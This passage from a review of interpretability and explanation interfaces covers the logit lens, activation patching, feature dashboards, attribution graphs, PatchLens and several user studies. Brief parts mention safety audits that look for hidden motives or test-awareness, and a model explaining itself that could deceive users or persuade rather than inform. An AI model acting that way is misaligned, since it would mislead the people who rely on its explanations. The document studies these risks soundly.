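With the highlights, people agreed with the model slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven of them began moving towards the correct answer, then found reasons to accept the model's wrong one. Similar cases gave them a way to check the prediction. If half of the similar heartbeats were normal and half abnormal, a physician could look for the difference between the two groups and decide which one the patient's heartbeat resembled. Participants often asked for more information rather than rejecting the wrong prediction outright, which would also be a good outcome in a hospital. Each person saw only four wrong predictions per display, and individual results varied widely.

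The editor did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further, though ten participants used it to test their ideas about the model. One physician thought the model had called a heartbeat abnormal because it was narrow, so they stretched it and saw the similar cases shift towards normal, as expected. Others could not explain the changes they saw. The students in particular often did not know what to test. The sepsis tool might therefore let physicians change the inputs freely, while people with less medical knowledge might do better with a few suggested changes.

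### Interactive explanations of images

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) compared static and interactive explanations of a bird-identification model. The 24 participants, who varied in their knowledge of birds and machine learning, saw heatmaps of the important areas of a photo, bar charts that scored parts such as the wings, and image regions that the model had supposedly matched to its training photos.

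Each type of explanation had a static version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a slider for hiding the less important parts. The second showed the name or position of a body part when the user pointed at the explanation. The third had six menus for changing the bird, such as turning a red wing blue, which could change both the prediction and the explanation.

The slider and the labels helped people find what they were looking for. Twelve participants said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming, and 18 liked the labels. They also rated the labels the best way to connect areas of the image with parts of the bird.

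The menus had clearer drawbacks. Twenty participants found them useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used them to correct their misreading of a bar chart. But 12 found them overwhelming. With two options in each of six menus, there were 64 possible birds, and a single change could alter several parts of the explanation. Eleven participants had trouble separating the effects of combined changes. Most solved this themselves, and in 61 of 72 trials they changed one thing and reset it before trying the next.

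Panigrahi and colleagues therefore recommend that a tool allow only one change at a time and offer a limited set of changes. They also recommend a static default view that shows enough for a first interpretation without overwhelming users, who can then choose whether to interact. In the sepsis tool, this view would have to show the answer to the nurse's question without any clicks.

These recommendations come mostly from what people said and did during trials of about two minutes. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study could not test whether interaction helps people discover something true about a real model. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that interaction could even mislead users if they keep changing the image until the explanation fits what they already believe.

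### Naming what the model has learned

An operator may suspect that an image model relies on shadows or faces, but the model's inputs are only pixels. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021), by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, presents ConceptExtract, a tool that lets people define concepts like these by giving examples.

The tool first cuts the images into patches and records the network's activations for each one. It then places similar patches close together on the screen, and can mark the patches that come from images the network got wrong. Suppose the operator notices a group of patches with orange and black stripes among the errors. They label four or five patches that show stripes and the same number that don't. A small second network learns from these examples in about 50 seconds and scores every patch from 0 to 1 for whether it shows stripes.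 The operator corrects its most confident mistakes and retrains it until all the high-scoring patches show stripes. The tool then estimates how much stripes matter for each of the original network's answers.

In one demonstration, human faces were important for recognising a tench, like the fishermen's fingers in the earlier example. In another, a network that looks for lost cargo on roads tended to miss objects in the shadow of trees. Zhao and colleagues added artificial shadows to the training images. The overlap between the areas marked as cargo and the true cargo areas then rose from 50.6% to 53.1% for this network, and from 57.4% to 58.6% for a second one. These gains are consistent with shadows causing the misses, though some of the benefit may have come from more varied training images.

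The method works only if the network's activations distinguish the concept from other things. When the tool used the road network to find dogs, about half of its 50 most confident patches were correct, compared with about 90% when it used a general image classifier. The road network had learned to separate cargo, road and background, a task that requires little ability to tell dogs from other objects. Difficulty extracting a concept may therefore be a sign that the network does not represent it well.

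Operators can also find only the concepts they think to look for. Zhao and colleagues tested the tool through their own case studies and asked one industry expert for feedback after a demonstration, so it is unclear how well other operators would do with it.

### Learning a concept from the model

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In a 2025 paper in the journal *PNAS*, Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have yet. They searched its activations for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, then kept those that another network could learn from example positions and that seemed to be missing from human games.

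Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The final positions were new to the grandmasters, so they could not repeat moves they had seen. But there were only four of them, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves without a definition in words, so they may have drawn a useful lesson that differs from the concept in the network. They also know chess exceptionally well, so the result is little evidence of what a beginner could learn this way.

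### How common interactive explanations are

Most published explanation interfaces offer much less than these tools. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, reviewed 53 papers that involved users in some way. Of the 46 that presented an interface, they classed 24 as interactive. Many of these 24 let people do little more than click through a fixed series of explanations. Only two papers had an interface where people could ask questions in a conversation.

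The survey covers only papers in the ACM Digital Library up to May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT. In 2025, Panigrahi and colleagues still described explanations of image models as mostly static. Researchers have built new interactive tools since the survey, including PatchLens for language models, but individual tools do not show whether interactive explanations have become more common overall.

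## Reading out the internals of language models

Caruana and colleagues could draw their whole pneumonia model in 56 charts because it had only 46 inputs, each with a name. A language model takes in text of any length. The same word may determine the answer to one prompt and make no difference to another, so no single curve can show its effect.

A language model's internal numbers are hard to display because there are so many of them and none has a name. Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and each layer produces a list of 2,304 numbers for every token, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about six million numbers. A tool has to turn some of them into something people can read, usually words, and every method leaves something out.

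### The logit lens

A language model normally scores possible next tokens only after its last layer. It compares the final activation with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, or logit. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, to see which token the model would choose if it had to stop there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

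probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, and norm rescales it. W holds the weights the model uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output.

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", Lincroft and colleagues used the lens to read layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B at the word "Tower". The lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither word would normally come straight after "The Eiffel Tower", so the lens seems to have detected information the model has stored about the tower.

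Such a result is easy to overinterpret. In a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues, a participant looking for gender stereotypes wrote a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the top token in the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The lens shows that "steward" was readable in those middle layers, but not whether it influenced the answer, because later layers can overwrite what earlier ones contain. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

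The lens works badly on some models because it assumes that the middle layers store information in the same form as the last one. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, earlier research found that its readouts favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail completely on the BLOOM and OPT models. Researchers have built two main alternatives:

- **The tuned lens** adds a trained conversion for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic object that it therefore tends to skip to the final answer and hide the steps in between.
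- **The Jacobian lens**, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates how a small change in an activation would change the output, averaged over many prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that it still mostly reads single tokens and works best in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The word displayed therefore depends partly on the choice of lens. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer that lets users read every cell with two lenses, then edit the cell to test their reading. If the lenses give different words, users at least know not to take either as a plain fact about the model.

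### Activation patching

To find out whether the model uses some piece of information, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. Activation patching does this in three runs:

1. In the source run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The tool saves the activations.
2. In the target run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
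3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the tool replaces one activation with the saved one from the same layer of the source run. The later layers then do their work with the replacement.

Lincroft and colleagues replaced the layer-20 activation at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the one at "Tower". The answer changed to "Paris", so the model must have used something in that activation.

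The patch also copies anything else the model has stored there about the Eiffel Tower, so it does not show which part of the activation mattered. The model may store the same information elsewhere, and the same patch may do nothing for another pair of landmarks. Researchers usually repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and prompts before they draw a general conclusion.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the relevant information may be somewhere else or the prompts may be poorly chosen. A researcher would try again, but a beginner may conclude that the tool is broken.

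### Feature dashboards

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a long list. Each item is a feature in the internal sense, a pattern that may stand for something such as plants or superheroes. The autoencoder works in two steps:

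z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first step turns the activation x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. The second uses z to rebuild an approximation of x, written x̂. The autoencoder learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and f is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping the number of active features small. A published set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b turns the 2,304 numbers in each layer's activation into 16,384 possible features, or about 426,000 across all 26 layers.

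Nobody can look through that many features by hand. Neuronpedia, an open-source website, gives each feature a dashboard showing the passages that activate it most, the tokens it makes more likely and how often it is active. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether a feature activates, and can search more than 50 million features and similar patterns. Another language model has also written short labels for many features, based on their top passages.

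*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a label can mislead. The tool lets people search for a concept, look at matching features on a map and test them. A search for "plant" led to a feature in layer 4 labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics", but one of the passages that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature seemed to respond mainly to the word, but the label mentioned only one of the word's meanings.

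ConceptViz helps people notice this by plotting how strongly each passage activates the feature against how closely the passage matches the label. The factory passage stood out because it activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly. But the search relies on the labels, so people may never find a feature whose label is wrong.

The tool also lets users steer the model by adding or subtracting a feature while the model generates text. When the prompt was about a beautiful garden, adding the plant feature produced more text about plants, and suppressing it moved the text towards the surroundings and the visitor's feelings. Steering shows that a feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the feature influenced the model's original answer, because users can turn the feature up far beyond its usual strength. A dashboard alone is even weaker evidence, because it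 shows only that the feature was active. The dashboards also leave out any part of the model's activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Li and colleagues asked 12 computer science students with some knowledge of sparse autoencoders to try ConceptViz. The students looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then explored a concept of their choice. They rated the tool between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on ten questions about its usefulness and ease of use. These ratings show that the students liked ConceptViz, but Li and colleagues did not check whether the students' interpretations were right or compare the tool with another one.

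### Attribution graphs

A dashboard shows one feature at a time, whereas an attribution graph shows how features, input words and possible outputs affect one another as the model processes a prompt. For example, if someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph might connect "Dallas" to a feature for Texas, and that feature to the answer "Austin". The operator could see that the model had probably identified the state first.

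Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first build a "replacement model", in which simpler components imitate parts of the original network. These components work with readable features, so a program can trace how one feature affects another. The *circuit-tracer* program computes the direct effect of each active feature and input token on every other feature and possible output, according to its page on PyPI, a catalogue of Python software. The graph also contains "error nodes", which stand for what the imitation missed.

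An attribution graph therefore partly describes the replacement model, and arrows that are accurate for that model may not hold for the original. To check, the operator can change a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph implies. In the Dallas example, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". If the answer remains "Austin", the graph omits or misdescribes something important.

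Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) itself describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since narrowed some of these gaps by adding explanations of attention, the part of the network that moves information from one position in the text to another. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are still fairly small.

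Some newer tools replace the graph with sentences by passing an activation to a second language model, which describes it or answers questions about it. Sentences are easier to read, but the second model could fluently describe something that is not in the activation. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) report that people mainly use these tools for safety audits, such as looking for hidden motives or signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. Their survey of tools for working with model internals found that most are for expert auditors and few are for the general public.

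### How PatchLens adapts these methods for beginners

PatchLens is one of those few. Before designing it, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine-learning research. The students used a programming notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. Ten finished the tutorial, and nine of them found something potentially interesting using their own prompts.

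The students had much more trouble working out what their findings meant. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to display the lens's output, and students struggled to connect the charts to the model. They were also confused that the model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, and explaining this took up much of the session. One student produced more charts than they could read. Several wanted to change the model's activations to see whether it used what the lens had shown them.

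Afterwards, the students who had been most confident at the start felt less able to explain how language models produce text. Lincroft and colleagues think these students had become more realistic, because they were also making good observations about the model.

The design of PatchLens follows from these problems:

- **Words in a grid.** Each row is a position in the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell shows the token that the lens ranks highest. Clicking on a cell opens a list of other likely tokens.
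- **One place for reading and changing.** Dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another performs the patch, and a third grid shows the result in the same form.
- **Prompts that work.** The tutorial starts with prompts that its authors have already checked. A badly chosen prompt can produce only punctuation or part of a word, which a beginner may not know how to interpret.
- **Limits next to results.** Short explanations in each view tell people what the method can and cannot show.

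Lincroft and colleagues use the basic logit lens, even though it is less accurate than the alternatives, because the alternatives need fitting to each model and add another step to explain. Users can patch only one activation at a time, which keeps the experiment simple but rules out the wider search a researcher would do.

The team tested the first full version with ten other philosophy students. Nine completed a standard usability questionnaire, and their scores averaged 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The team added more guidance and explanations but kept the crowded grid that two students had complained about, to let people see how a prediction develops across many layers at once.

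### What 61 beginners learned

The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that runs GPT-2, a small, old language model, and explains its parts through an interactive diagram. Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how it works, and randomly assigned each to one tool. Participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

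| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Share of answers correct | 57% | 67% |
| Average self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The PatchLens group scored 1.22 questions lower on average than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The true difference could be anything from a large advantage for Transformer Explainer to a very small one for PatchLens. The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more, so it does not show that the tools teach equally well.

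The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. All four possible answers to one question mentioned the model's "weights" (its parameters), a term that Transformer Explainer uses but the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without this question, the gap falls to 0.91 out of 12.

People in the PatchLens group rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, but scored lower. Their self-ratings were too high for their scores on six of nine topics, compared with one topic for the other group. The difference in average ratings could be due to chance, and the comparison by topic is only descriptive. These results give no reason to think that working with a model's internals helps people judge their own understanding.

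The difference in mental demand, which favours PatchLens, is more reliable (p = 0.009). It may be partly because PatchLens users had less to learn, since the tutorial taught very little technical vocabulary. When asked what had been confusing or could be better, PatchLens users more often mentioned trouble using the interface (35% against 10%), and Transformer Explainer users more often mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge (45% against 10%). These figures are only a rough guide because they come from short written answers that two researchers often categorised differently at first.

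PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Some of this difference comes from the tools' designs. PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its tutorial repeatedly suggests trying a new one, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded.

The tutorial uses a question about a favourite colour to show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. One participant adapted this to ask "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Others wrote their own versions of the examples about landmarks and arithmetic. The participants had learned a kind of question they could ask about a new subject, which is useful for anyone who has to investigate a model.

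The test covered only topics that people could learn from either tool. Participants did not have to read a lens grid or explain a patch, so the test could not show whether they had also learned to interpret the answers. The study shows that beginners can carry out these experiments on a model with 70 billion parameters. Other tests are needed to find out whether they can draw the right conclusions from the experiments or find hidden behaviour.

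### Showing people their chatbot's personality

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried a much simpler readout in *Neural Transparency*. Their tool is for people who create a chatbot by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It shows a round chart of the traits the chatbot is likely to have, such as empathy, honesty or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too easily).

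To find a direction for empathy in the model's activations, the researchers had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same questions under two kinds of instructions, some asking for compassion and others for detachment. They averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers b that points from detached towards empathetic. The tool then takes the activation a at the last token of the user's system prompt and calculates:

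score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score measures how far the activation points in the empathetic direction. The tool rescales the score so people can compare traits on one chart.

Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits before seeing any scores. Their predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty than the tool measured, and less sycophancy. Still, people who predicted more of a trait generally had chatbots that scored higher on it.

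"Misjudged" here means that people disagreed with the tool. The researchers did not check the scores against how the chatbots behaved in conversation. They also had to convert people's ratings to the tool's scale, and they acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

Forty-two participants saw the chart, and the other 38 did not. After chatting for up to ten minutes, those who saw it trusted their chatbot more, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = 0.042). They also found the chart helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7.

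There is little reason to think the extra trust was warranted. People who saw the chart did not feel better able to predict unwanted behaviour, and their finished chatbots had similar traits to the other group's. Warranted trust should rise when a chatbot behaves well and fall when it doesn't, but the study compared only the two groups' average trust, so it did not test this.

The increase in trust may be due to chance. Trust after the chat was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach the usual threshold for significance. If the chart had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach that threshold about 40% of the time. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed from before to after the chat.

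The scores were also much better for some traits than others. In a test with system prompts that asked for a trait at five strengths, the requested strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. A chart that uses the same kind of bar for every trait hides this difference. Still, one participant noticed that the chart showed little honesty even though they had asked for it, and the chatbot then gave them false information. Such warnings could be valuable if they were reliable.

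### Checking a model's written reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasoning in ordinary language. People can read it without knowing about activations, but a long solution is tiring to check. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a better display helps people find mistakes.

In one study, 125 university students each checked ten solutions to school maths problems and named the first faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. The students were randomly assigned to see the solutions in one of four forms: plain text, text shown one step at a time, something like computer code, or a graph of the steps.

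| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdict scores are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average with any display. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the study gives little evidence of how often the displays would make people see errors that aren't there.

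Finding the faulty step is a better test because the answer is much harder to guess. Participants were significantly better at this with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. But the displays also added colours, a summary of the problem and a layout that kept the question in view, so the improvement may not come from the interaction itself. The differences in time between individual displays were too small to be reliable.

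For someone who only wants to check an answer, such a display may be more useful than any view of the activations. But a student who finds a wrong multiplication knows only that the solution is wrong, not what happened inside the model to produce it. A correct written solution also does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

### Letting the model teach its user

With all of these tools, operators have to decide what to look at. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that the model could guide them. In "agentic interpretability", a language model helps a person understand it through conversation. It tracks what the person knows and where they seem confused, and offers explanations or suggestions without waiting for them to ask the right question.

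The main argument for explaining models through conversation is that the writer of a fixed explanation has to guess what readers need. A physician may need an explanation of log-odds but not of lactate, and a data scientist may need the opposite. A good teacher would notice and adjust. Kim and colleagues also hope that models could teach people ideas that no human has had. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had to study its moves on their own, while a model that could talk might choose puzzles just beyond a player's ability and answer questions about them.

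They think this is urgent because people may otherwise fall further behind the models they use. In 2025, they argued for developing such methods while most models still cooperate. Their examples are hypothetical, and they did not test whether people learn more this way.

A model's explanation of its own workings is another output, and it may not match what the network does. Such explanations can still be useful, as in Hong and Roth's study, but Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length alone can make people more confident in them. A model that has detailed information about its listener could be even more convincing, because it could give the explanation that person is most likely to accept. Developers who trained it to make people feel they had understood could end up rewarding persuasion over truth.

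Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool if a model successfully deceives people. They also expect conversations to miss important behaviour, and recommend inspecting the network directly for high-stakes safety work. But they see a way to combine conversation with inspection, which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. A researcher would change something inside the model and ask it to explain the effect. The researcher would know what had changed, so a false explanation would be easier to catch. A beginner who relies on the model because they can't use the other tools would not have this protection.

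Testing such a teacher is also difficult. The user's replies shape each explanation, so no two people receive the same one, and a conversation that helps one person may not help another. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of some users, but still want to measure practical results, such as whether developers find bugs faster. A simulation task after the lesson would be another good test, as long as someone other than the model chose the prompts.

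## Checking where a simple display misleads

An operator can find a display easy to read and still form a false belief about the model. The table shows four ways this could happen with the sepsis tool.

| Problem | Example | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| A surrogate departs from the model | The display shows a single rule about heart rate, while the model weighs every reading | A patient with a normal heart rate always gets a low score |
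| A summary drops rare cases | The display gives the model's accuracy for all patients together, and few of them are transplant patients, whose drugs can suppress a fever | The model works equally well for transplant patients |
| A label is broader than what it names | A bar labelled "kidney function" covers only one of the two kidney tests the model uses | The kidneys have little effect on the score |
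| A true statement suggests something unsaid | The display correctly ranks temperature as the most important input overall | This patient's temperature raised their score |

Labels can also be too narrow. The bar labelled "lactate" partly reflects a doctor's decision to order the test, and the "plant" feature in ConceptViz also responded to a factory.

### How soundness and completeness affect understanding

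The music-recommender experiment by Kulesza and colleagues compared several ways of simplifying an explanation. The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. Each named five artists they wanted to hear. The recommender found the 15 people with the most similar taste among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and picked 20 more artists from their listening. It then chose songs by these artists using 100 decision trees that used properties such as tempo and loudness.

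Participants listened to up to eight songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the computer had picked each song. Everyone had a full list of the song properties that the recommender used. The rest of the explanation differed between four groups:

| Soundness and completeness | People | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Recommender's confidence | Diagram of the whole process |
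|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium, medium | 5 | One tree that imitates all 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High, low | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low, high | 4 | A rule about one property | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding of the recommender from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect statements the person made about it. Three of the four best scores came from the group with the fullest explanation, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium group to do best and the group with the fullest explanation to be overwhelmed.

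High soundness did not help much without high completeness. The group that saw the real trees but little else had some of the worst scores. People who saw the real trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others.

Very low soundness caused different problems. Participants who saw the one-property rule reported more mental demand, and three of them gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. One could not understand why the explanation mentioned loudness so often. Participants rightly doubted the explanation's accuracy, but they also thought it left out important information, even though it was one of the two most complete. Across all the groups, people's ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, so they apparently could not tell whether an explanation was inaccurate or incomplete.

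The study was qualitative and had only four or five people in each group, so one unusually talkative participant could change the result. Kulesza and colleagues did not test whether the patterns they describe could be due to chance. Sessions also lasted up to two hours, while the nurse has one minute. The study is a good reason to try a fuller explanation, but it cannot show that fuller explanations are generally better.

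Baer and colleagues tested soundness alone in a much larger study. Their highlights overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the curve that determined the simulated AI's answer. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. They were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so designers should not assume 85% is safe. Less sound highlights mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance.

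### Surrogates that fail on new data

How well a surrogate agrees with a model depends on the inputs used to compare them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small language models trained on sequences of brackets such as "([])[]". To predict the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

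The researchers simplified the attention step, which determines how much weight each earlier bracket receives. They then compared the original and simplified models in two ways. One was the share of inputs for which both made the same prediction. The other was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of weights P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

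KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of p × log(p / m) over all the earlier brackets, where p and m are a bracket's weights in P and M. It is zero when the two sets of weights are identical. This second comparison matters because two models can give the same answer while relying on different brackets.

One simplification compressed the numbers behind the attention weights to as few as four dimensions. On bracket arrangements from the training data, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new arrangements.

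Another simplification put all the weight on a single bracket. It matched the original model well except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. This kind of error is more dangerous for an operator, who would expect the model to handle cases it gets wrong.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the models less closely on code in other languages, such as JavaScript and Go. The gaps were larger for precise tasks such as matching brackets than for predictions with many nearby clues. All these models were still small, and the gap may be larger or smaller in other tools. But these results show that near-perfect agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence of agreement on new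 ones.

### Sound charts of a faulty model

A sound chart can mislead someone who takes it as a fact about the world, as can the asthma term in the pneumonia model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used charts of an additive model, and five used SHAP charts of a model that combined many decision trees.

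The researchers built common problems into the data or the questions, then counted how many people noticed each one:

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
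| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The questions raised the two problems most people noticed, and did so fairly directly, but participants had to be suspicious of a chart to notice the others.

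The spike at age 38 accurately showed what the model had learned from the altered data, which was that 38-year-olds often earn a lot. One participant saw the spike and decided it made sense without knowing the reason for it. The two education inputs are an example of a misleading label, because each bar shows only part of education's effect on the model.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw normal charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. The people who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were, and they rated the model just as ready for use. One of them explained why the inputs on an altered chart made sense for a high earner.

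In the survey, about two-thirds of people rated the model as more ready for use than not. People with more experience of machine learning gave lower ratings. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores meant on charts of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the other types of chart. Participants could not explore the data themselves, which may have made the problems harder to find.

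### What people infer from true explanations

The experiment in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* used only true explanations, so any misunderstanding came from how people read them. The 200 participants, most without a technical background, saw explanations of a glass-box model that predicts disease risk from up to seven measurements. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained the answer for only one of the statements.

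| Explanation | Correct when the explanation gave the answer | What the explanation did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of inputs by overall importance | 68% | Whether an input raises or lowers the risk |
| Chart of how two inputs affect one prediction | 85% | Whether these are the most important inputs |
| Smallest change that would alter a prediction | 53% | Whether the inputs to change are the most important |
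| Full structure of the model | 50% | The combined effect of several inputs |

People did much worse when the right answer was "cannot infer". At best, for the smallest change, they were right 39% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing among three answers. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for about 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. The importance ranking and the two-input chart were easier to understand than the other explanations, but people also drew more unsupported conclusions from them.

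People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the importance ranking or the full structure were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell. A technical background made no detectable difference to how often people recognised this, though more educated participants did somewhat better.

The test may exaggerate the problem, because a statement such as "higher insulin would increase the risk" can suggest a conclusion people would not have reached on their own. But operators often have questions like this already. A nurse who sees temperature at the top of a ranking will probably want to know whether it raised this patient's score.

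### What wrong explanations do to people

An explanation can also be wrong about the case itself, for instance by describing fluid in the lungs that is not there. This differs from low soundness, because a text may describe an X-ray correctly even though the model relied on something else in the image. Studies of factual errors therefore show how explanations influence people, but not whether a display matches its model.

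In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) gave people correct answers with wrong explanations. The 160 participants sorted photos of buildings into three architectural styles, including Art Deco and Art Nouveau. The wrong explanations mentioned details visible in the photo but gave the characteristics of another style. Participants had different kinds of help with 12 buildings, then classified six more without help and described each style in writing.

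| Help from the AI | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answers and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the harm from wrong explanations a "misinformation effect", a term from research on how false information distorts memory. Their results only partly support this claim. While the AI was helping, people given wrong explanations did worse than those given correct ones (p = 0.021). Afterwards, the gap between these groups was nine percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.085), and people who had seen wrong explanations did about as well as those who had seen only answers.

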